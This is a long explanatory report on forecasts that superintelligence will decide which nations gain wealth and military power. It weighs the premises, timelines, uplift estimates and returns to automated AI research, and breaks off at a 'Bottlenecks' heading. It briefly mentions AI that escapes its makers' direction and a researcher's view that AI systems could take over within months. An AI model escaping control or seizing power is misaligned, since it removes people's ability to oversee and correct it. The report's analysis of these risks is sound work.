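# Forecasts that superintelligence will decide the success or failure of nations, and the evidence for them

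## What do these forecasts say, and what would have to be true for them to hold?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI that would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some heads of AI companies, former officials and security analysts predict that it will arrive soon and will then matter more to a country's wealth and military strength than anything else it has. Many of them say governments should therefore invest in AI immediately. Other specialists expect AI to be very important in the way railways and electricity were, with the benefit going to whoever uses it well.

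The forecasts mainly concern a contest between the United States and China. In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal calls the AI world bipolar. By his figures, as of May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in the clusters of chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 per cent. Segal adds that AI's effect on geopolitics will depend on how the technology develops, and that superintelligence "is not a given".

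### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. For example, an AGI could do the whole job of an office temp who answers the post, reconciles the accounts and learns an unfamiliar booking system within a week, including the parts of the job nobody wrote down, while a chess program could do none of it. Definitions vary, but Jacob Stokes uses much the same one in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

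*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A phone app can now beat the world chess champion every time, and a superintelligence would have that sort of margin in tax law, drug design and nearly everything else people do with their minds. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the terms "powerful AI" and "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" instead. The second term covers the number of copies at work as well as the ability of each one.

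Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, however the AI works. Many narrow systems could together be transformative without any of them being an AGI, and a superintelligence would not be transformative if nobody used it.

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. When someone asks a chatbot a question, chips in a data centre generate the answer, and a company with twice the chips can serve roughly twice as many people. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient for developing the most advanced models, known as frontier models.

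National power is harder to define. Clancy and Naugle (2026) define it in *AI Sovereignty* as all the resources and capabilities a nation can use to pursue its goals, and sort them into diplomatic, informational, military and economic instruments. A country that wants its neighbour to reopen a border crossing to lorries, for example, can send an ambassador, put its case on television, threaten a tariff or move troops towards the frontier. Whether any of this works depends on what the neighbour can do in return, so power is always relative.

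### Three claims that writers run together

The modest claim is that AI will be one important source of national strength. The RAND researchers Pavel, Ke and colleagues wrote in *AI and Geopolitics* (2023) that nations "could see their power rise or fall" depending on how they harness and manage AI. *The Great AI Game* (2026), from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes AI as becoming "a foundational source of economic and military power". Oil and good universities are also important sources of strength, and a government could accept this claim without changing its policies much.

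The adoption claim is stronger: a country's strength will depend mainly on how widely and how well it uses AI. People usually cite *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, which says that "successful AI adoption will be a determining factor in national strength". Read strictly, this sentence falls between the modest claim and the adoption claim, because "a determining factor" leaves room for others.

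The dominance claim is that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the starkest version in 2024, writing in the *The Free World Must Prevail* section of *Situational Awareness* that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Such a position is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that lets one actor secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals indefinitely. Amodei comes close to the same view in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). If something like the country of geniuses arrives soon, Amodei writes, AI will probably be "the dominant source of military and economic power" for any nation, and a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. This forecast is conditional and applies to a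 nation whose rival lacks powerful AI or trails by years. Amodei does not claim that a lead of a few weeks would be decisive.

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains arguments for both of the stronger claims. It combines deterrence through the threat of sabotage, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and what it calls competitiveness. The economic half of the competitiveness argument begins with labour. Wealth and population used to underpin a state's influence. A large body of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could rival a skilled workforce, so a country could turn capital into labour by buying them. The number of agents it can run depends on its chips, so a country short of chips would be short of workers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want high-end chips made at home instead of only in Taiwan, and easier immigration for AI scientists.

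The military half of the argument is that adopting a technology well can matter more than inventing it. Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany, which adopted them systematically, eclipsed it in the Second. The paper applies this lesson to superintelligence, which might supply the plans for a comprehensive missile defence, though how fast a country built one could still depend on the industry it already had. The paper therefore recommends securing drone supplies and working AI into command systems and cyber operations. It also recommends legal rules for AI agents and measures to keep politics stable while automation spreads.

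This favours the country that adopts well over the one that invents first. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors who overran the Aztecs. The two positions are compatible only if that country remains the sole possessor long enough for its factories to build what the superintelligence designs.

### Six premises

Jake Sullivan, formerly the US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman observe in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every confident policy argument about AI rests on hidden assumptions. People who put frontier research first assume that breakthroughs compound and are hard to copy. People who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. For the dominance claim, taken as a reason to invest now, the assumptions come to six:

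1. Superintelligence, or something near it, arrives early enough to bear on decisions that governments are making now.
2. AI speeds up its own development by doing the work of AI research. In the strong version this produces an intelligence explosion, a period of rapidly accelerating progress.
3. The country that has the AI converts it into wealth, and grows much richer than countries without it.
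4. That country also converts it into military power great enough to overcome well-armed rivals.
5. The lead lasts. Fast followers, who match a breakthrough soon after the leader and usually at lower cost, do not arrive before the leader has made its position permanent.
6. National spending changes which country leads.

"Whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate" becomes advice about next year's budget only with two of the premises in this list, early arrival and the effect of national spending. The claim could be true even if superintelligence arrived in 2090, or if the winning country's government had spent nothing on it. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025), a memo that calls for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, assumes that a government can decide the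 outcome.

The modest claim requires almost none of these conditions. It holds if AI gives a nation some gain in wealth or military strength, and AI roughly like today's could do that even if superintelligence never arrived.

The adoption claim needs stronger premises about wealth and arms, because AI now has to outweigh a country's other assets. It also requires lasting differences between countries in diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, government and armed forces. It does not require early arrival, self-acceleration or a lasting lead in invention, since a country can adopt models that foreigners built. Public money might still help, by paying for training or power lines, without changing who leads at the frontier. The European Union, India, Japan and others are counting on something like this. Segal reports that they hope diffusion will matter as much as innovation, if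 not more. But Segal also warns that they may never catch up if advanced models can rapidly improve themselves and developing them continues to require colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital. Strong evidence of self-acceleration would therefore support the dominance claim and weaken the adoption claim, although people often cite it for both.

An argument that needs six premises to be true is weaker than it seems when each premise is considered separately. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 53 per cent. The probabilities need to be conditional because the premises support one another. Fast self-acceleration, for example, would make both an early arrival and a lasting lead more likely,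 so multiplying six estimates made as if the premises were unrelated would give too low a total.

A low total isn't a reason to dismiss the case either, when the stakes are this large. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) explicitly considers effects it describes as "perhaps unlikely but significant". Its eight scenarios differ in who gains. According to Geopolitic.ro's summary (2025), centralised development might empower the United States in one scenario, decentralised development could empower its rivals in another, and in a third the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction.

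### From a capability to power

The dominance claim tends to leave out how owning a capable AI would make a country richer or better defended. Stokes's report for CNAS is largely about that step. In it, Stokes supposes, rather than forecasts, that AGI exists or is imminent, and uses "informed speculation" to examine how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose from it.

Building AGI would not automatically bring a state geopolitical dominance. The state would have to apply it, and the AGI would have to be able to do specific valuable tasks and do them cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. A customs service could hand its paperwork to an AGI, for example, and end up paying more for compute than it had paid its clerks, without clearing lorries any faster. Stokes thinks that converting AGI into geopolitical dominance could sometimes prove unworkable.

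The report proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, where AI pursues aims its makers did not intend or escapes their direction
- downstream political effects

Growth and military capability correspond to the premises about wealth and arms. Influence over information is another route to power, and it depends on foreigners using a country's systems. Stokes recommends that the United States offer other countries AGI products compatible with democracy and limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure. Loss of control and political upheaval can weaken the country that built the AGI. Stokes wants programmes to cushion the effects on society for fear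 that cohesion will deteriorate at home and abroad. The six premises leave out these risks. This is a real gap in the dominance claim, because a country could satisfy the premises about growth and weapons and still end up weaker.

Stokes also divides the future into phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it alone, or both have it. The dominance claim is about the phase when one state has it alone. That phase may be hard to recognise, since Stokes allows that AGI's emergence might be gradual and impossible to observe. It may also be short. The report recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the country in second place can still recover.

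### What would count as evidence

AI developers usually report progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores over several years are evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive early, because they indicate what AI can do and how fast that is changing. Forecasters can extrapolate from them, at some risk. When the tasks are pieces of AI research, the scores are also evidence about whether AI will accelerate its own development. A better measure of that is uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a given kind of work, combined with a check that faster work leads to faster progress overall. Testimony from inside the companies is also some evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reports that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors.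 Amodei is well placed to know, but also heads a company with a great deal at stake.

Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) judged benchmark-based definitions of AI poorly suited to assessing strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate substantial parts of research and development, work on its own over long periods, or affect military and strategic outcomes.

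A benchmark score provides almost no evidence for or against the other four premises, because it measures a model, not a country's power relative to other countries. If a new model raises the best score on some test from 40 to 90 per cent, but every government can rent an equally good model six months later, the ranking of nations may not change at all. Counting chips has a similar weakness. Clancy and Naugle propose a notional measure of national power in AI, based on a country's total computing capacity and its number of frontier models. This measure assumes that computing capacity and models translate into power, which the other premises have to establish.

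Evidence about wealth would have to come from national accounts. They would need to show output per head rising faster in the countries that build advanced AI than in those that only use it, because growth shared by both would support only the weaker claims. For military power, the best evidence would be wars and realistic exercises in which the side with better AI beats an opponent with comparable conventional forces, at a cost it can sustain. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei two questions that a higher benchmark score would not settle: how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and logistics are left out of the account.

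Evidence on whether one country can keep a lasting lead would come from how long rivals take to match its breakthroughs. If that time grows as models improve, and matching becomes more expensive, the premise of a lasting lead gains support. If it stays at a few months, the premise loses support, unless AI speeds up its own development so much that a few months' head start is enough to secure the lead.

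The effect of national spending is the hardest to establish, because we would have to estimate what companies would have done anyway. For the United States, Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal non-defence spending on AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. A public programme could change which country leads only if it added substantially to that private investment or provided something companies cannot buy.

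## When do forecasters expect superintelligence, and what do they assume?

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive differ by decades. In November 2026, members of one forecasting group gave chances of 35 to 65 per cent that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Six months earlier, the median expert on a large panel had given 2050 for a milestone that sounds nearly the same. Forecasters call these predictions timelines. A good timeline spreads probability over many years, because a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is.

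### Three ways to make a timeline

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to measure something about AI for several years and extend the trend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled programmer two hours. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) estimates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days over the longer run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

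The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also extrapolates from the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. If that growth continued, their annual revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project admits there is "something silly" about this extrapolation, since every fast-growing technology sector so far has levelled off.

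Other forecasters model the inputs to AI research, mainly compute and labour, and estimate when there will be enough to build AGI. Early versions based their estimates of the compute needed on the human brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which also allowed for better algorithms, gave a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson later added AI's contribution to AI research and got 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and the same model with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

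The remaining way to forecast when superintelligence will arrive is to ask experts. The AI Futures Project is unimpressed by this method, because experts disagree widely and most seem not to have thought much about the question. Small changes in a question's wording can also shift their answers by years.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project combines trend lines with a model of research inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is its best-known member, and its model has become the usual reference for people who expect superintelligence soon. It tracks five milestones:

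- An automated coder can do all of an AI company's programming. The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do the rest of the research as well. A company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A superintelligent AI researcher beats the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.
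- Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or surpasses the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.
- Superintelligence beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

If the world chess champion were rated 500 points above the median professional, a player that met the last milestone, superintelligence, would be rated 1,000 points above the champion. The three milestones before TED-AI concern only AI research. A superhuman AI researcher might be no use for other work, such as planning the dredging of a port, and the project describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

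The model covers the milestones in three stages. The first, which ends with the automated coder, starts from METR's time-horizon trend and adjusts it. The trend would slow if chip production, investment or electricity fell behind, and AI that helps with AI research would speed it up. Even without that help, horizons might grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

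The second stage leads to the superhuman AI researcher and depends on research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A company with an automated coder could write the code for a thousand experiments in an afternoon but might have only enough chips to run twenty, so it would need to pick the most worthwhile ones. The speed of this stage therefore depends on how scarce chips are, how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes fully automatic, and how quickly that taste improves.

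In the last stage AI does all the research, and the outcome depends on whether each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. New ideas get harder to find, but AI also gets better at finding them. If its research taste improves fast enough, superintelligence can follow within months without any extra chips. Otherwise progress stops accelerating, and superintelligence has to wait for more compute. The project runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both outcomes occur. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60 per cent chance that it would follow within three. According to the project, data support only some of the model's numbers, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

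### Three anchors and a condition

One of those guesses that matters a lot is how capable AI must be before it can replace a company's programmers, which nobody has measured. The project first expressed this as a time horizon. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been so impressive. He also estimated that the horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

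The choice of test tasks matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's own set. It also estimates that they are two or three times shorter than on METR's set for tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work. A factor of 20 is a little over four doublings, so a forecaster who switched to the easily checked tasks without raising the threshold to match would bring the date forward by about 17 months at Kokotajlo's rate.

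*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains two more anchors that the project added in August 2026, the uplift that AI gives software engineers at the leading companies and the leading company's revenue. For revenue, the forecasters fit a curve to the company's earnings as its models improve, then guess how much it would be earning once it had an automated coder. They trust uplift most because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to replacing the programmers, though time horizons are easier to measure.

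For Kokotajlo, all three anchors gave similar dates. The paper describes this agreement as somewhat encouraging, but it is only mild support because Kokotajlo chose the uncertain inputs for each anchor.

The forecasts are also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, which headlines usually omit. A new licensing law, a treaty or a company's decision to wait for better security would all push the dates back, and the forecasts include no probability for any of these. A finance ministry using the dates to plan a budget would have to add its own estimate of such delays.

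On that condition, three colleagues using the same model and evidence gave different forecasts in August 2026 for when the automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo was 90 per cent confident that it would arrive by April 2030, Halstead by 2050 and Lifland by 2070.

The medians have also moved both later and earlier. When the project published its new model in December 2025, its date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than in its previous model, mostly because it had changed how it modelled AI's help with research. The project said that the modelling changes affected its views more than new evidence did. Between the start of 2026 and August, Kokotajlo's median then moved earlier, from late 2029 to late 2027, and Lifland's from early 2032 to January 2030.

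### A calculation with three inputs

Lifland and colleagues also give a version of the uplift method that fits on the back of an envelope. If U is the uplift, U = 1 means that AI gives no help and U = 2 means that work goes twice as fast. The part that AI contributes is U − 1, and the method assumes that this part doubles at a steady rate. The time until an automated coder arrives is then:

months = doubling time × log₂[(U at automated coder − 1) ÷ (U today − 1)]

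In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. So U − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median was half a year earlier, partly because in the full model AI's help with research speeds up the doublings.

Other inputs that the authors discuss give quite different dates:

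| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of U − 1 | Uplift at automated coder | Months needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 | May 2027 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months to the time needed to reach it, because U − 1 is growing so fast by then. That time is directly proportional to the doubling time. The starting value matters most when it is close to 1, because U − 1 is then tiny and needs several doublings to become noticeable.

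The best measurement available, from METR's study of developers, found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the calculation's result by almost a year. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, of which coding is only a part. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement that falls between these figures.

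The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those figures mean that U − 1 doubled every two months. The forecast uses about 3.5 months instead, because the latest model in the survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time again, to 5 months, out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The surveys would distort the growth rate if employees became more enthusiastic with each release, though not much if they always exaggerated by the same proportion. Anyone who believes the 1.04 figure also has reason to distrust these surveys, so the date could be later than April 2030.

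All of this concerns the automated coder, the earliest of the five milestones.

### The update of November 2026

Three months later the project moved its forecast dates much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI's contribution alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

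All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that TED-AI, which they also describe as AI able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. They cite METR's report as the largest single reason their forecasts changed.

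They tried several methods, most of them simple extrapolations, and the dates for a superhuman AI researcher vary by more than a year. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending a chart published by Anthropic, which shows how much of its research and development AI can do at various levels of independence, gives late 2027. Employees' reports of how much faster they work point to mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the project's full model, using only the simulated runs that matched the 1.7 figure. The model's dates moved later when the runs also had to show a modest AI contribution in May 2026.

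This kind of filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model's structure is sound. But if the model failed to predict the acceleration because of how it represents research, the remaining runs may be just as wrong about 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the overall picture.

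The underlying evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a published curve supports the 1.9 figure, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for judging its main conclusions. The 1.7 figure depends on the 80 per cent share, which is METR's own guess. Several of the simple extrapolations rely on what Anthropic or its staff reported about their own work, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from independent sources.

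### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest regular poll on these questions, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's experts are AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also questions members of the American public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP's eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

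In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened. AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

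The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median forecasts were a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it arrives. Allowing for the possibility that it doesn't lowers the experts' chances to roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, though multiplying medians in this way is only approximate.

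There is a great deal of doubt around the medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that in the panel's early rounds, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. It also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

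The AGI question asks when a panel will agree that AGI exists, which is probably later than when it first exists. If a system met the definition in 2035 but the panel took four more years to agree that it had, the correct answer would be 2039. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that some readers misread a similar question, which asked what share of panellists in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid. They took the answers for the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

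The panel also forecast METR's time horizons, where the three groups differed more. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. All three groups expected a time horizon of between 3 and 3.5 hours at the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth round, which asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline, and so provides no newer date for AGI.

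### Company leaders and sceptics

The heads of AI companies have mostly given earlier dates than the panel. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (April 2025) that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI but gave somewhat later medians, so *AI 2027* is not simply the prediction of AGI in 2027 that people often take it to be. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that superintelligence is "in sight", which Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted with the panel's slower forecasts.

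Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but called it unlikely to come true. AI companies raise money on the strength of such forecasts, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the forecasts wrong. Todd (2026) judged in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over the previous 18 months company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters had expected progress to be much slower than it was.

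METR's report also changed the forecasts of many independent commentators, though not all by as much as the AI Futures Project's. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

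*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most detailed reply to the project. Tadepalli had largely accepted METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but then reconsidered. The paper's main objection is that the report covers only the automation of AI research. A superhuman AI researcher might still need data from hospitals, courts or building sites to produce an AI that outperformed the best surgeons, judges and engineers, and collecting it could take years. Faster work by Anthropic's programmers would not give someone who already believed in this obstacle a reason to change their mind.

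Tadepalli also doubts that AI's help explains most of the acceleration. Anthropic may have given its researchers more compute for experiments, which alone would speed up progress. The self-reported speed-ups also look too high. If AI really made each researcher seven times faster, Tadepalli calculates, Anthropic should rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own staff about similar trade-offs, their answers implied that AI made them only about 1.3 times faster. But the question compared the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so that figure leaves out whatever help the older model already gave.

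Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between those of Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project. Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that this automation will lead to an intelligence explosion. A shortage of compute for experiments has not stopped the acceleration so far, but Davidson thinks it could later.

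### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Forecast dates depend partly on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation. The two answers are 69 years apart, though they should be close, since an occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks.

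Writers also use "superintelligence" for different milestones. Mowshowitz applies the word even to an AI that can only take over AI research. Tadepalli treats the project's forecast for TED-AI as a forecast of superintelligence, but TED-AI only has to match the top experts. If superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans, the 35 to 65 per cent is a forecast of an earlier milestone.

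The expert panel's AGI is easier to reach than TED-AI in one respect, because it has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional instead of matching the very best. It is harder to reach in other respects, because it has to be on sale at a tolerable price and most of a large panel has to agree that it exists. TED-AI could exist for months inside one company's data centre, at enormous cost, before anyone outside used it. The AI Futures Project also excludes deliberate delay from its forecast, while the panel was free to include it. The panel answered in the spring, six months before METR's report.

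These differences could explain several years of the gap between the project and the panel, but hardly two decades. Most of the rest must come from real disagreement about how fast AI is improving and whether skill at AI research carries over to everything else.

The right milestone for judging the premise of early arrival depends on how AI is supposed to make a country powerful. If a country could gain a decisive lead from an AI that its leading company used in secret, the relevant date is the project's forecast of when the system first exists. If strength comes from putting AI to work in tax offices, factories and armies, the panel's definition fits better, because it requires a product that people can buy and afford. Even the panel's slower forecast gives a one-in-five chance by 2039, which is within the working life of power stations and chip factories that governments are approving now.

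## Is AI speeding up the development of AI?

AI companies already hand much of their research work to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote a few per cent of the approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and over 80 per cent by May 2026. AI is doing part of the work, but the dominance claim also requires each AI to help build a better one, which then helps more, so that progress keeps getting faster.

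If AI greatly speeds up its own development, a company's six-month lead could mean a small difference in capability in January and an enormous one by December. Without that effect, the pace of progress depends on chips, money and the supply of good researchers, and a company six months behind is trying to catch a leader that improves at a fairly steady rate. How long a lead lasts in practice also depends on copying, theft and access to chips.

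### The feedback condition

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. Better software lets those chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, and they find further improvements. But the easy improvements come first. Deleting duplicated text from the training data, for instance, was an easy gain that a company can make only once. Each later gain takes more work, so progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

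Economists sum this up in a number called r, the returns to research effort. If research input doubles, software efficiency (the AI work a company gets from a given amount of compute) eventually doubles r times. When AI does the research, doubling efficiency also doubles research input, which produces another r doublings. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady if r is 1 and slows if r is below 1.

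Chan and colleagues write the model as

growth in A per unit of time = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is software efficiency, E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate increases over time only if λ is bigger than β, and r is simply λ ÷ β.

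Small differences in r greatly change the pace of progress. Software improvements alone have recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, with β equal to 1, the fifth doubling would take more than ten months if r were 0.7, and about six weeks if r were 1.4.

The best-known estimates, by Ho and Whitfill, put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages of these figures that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation, if r stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress. However, the 90 per cent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

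The data behind these numbers are also thin. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each subfield. Compute was growing quickly throughout the period, so some gains that seem to come from good ideas may have come from bigger computers. If so, r would be lower in a loop with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made to a model after its main training, and including them would raise r. Whatever its value now, r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't get more efficient for ever. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the evidence on r as inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive technological progress two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

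Another difficulty is that a single r treats research effort as one quantity that can simply be added up. If it were, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and hardly anyone believes that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which gives this example, therefore splits r in two. Efficiency returns describe how fast a company can multiply its automated researchers, capability returns describe how fast AI takes over tasks that only people could do, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

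Tadepalli's estimate is 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is improving. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement, but they occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so a near-even chance is about what one should expect from the data. The model assumes that a shortage of compute for experiments never delays the researchers.

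### Bottlenecks

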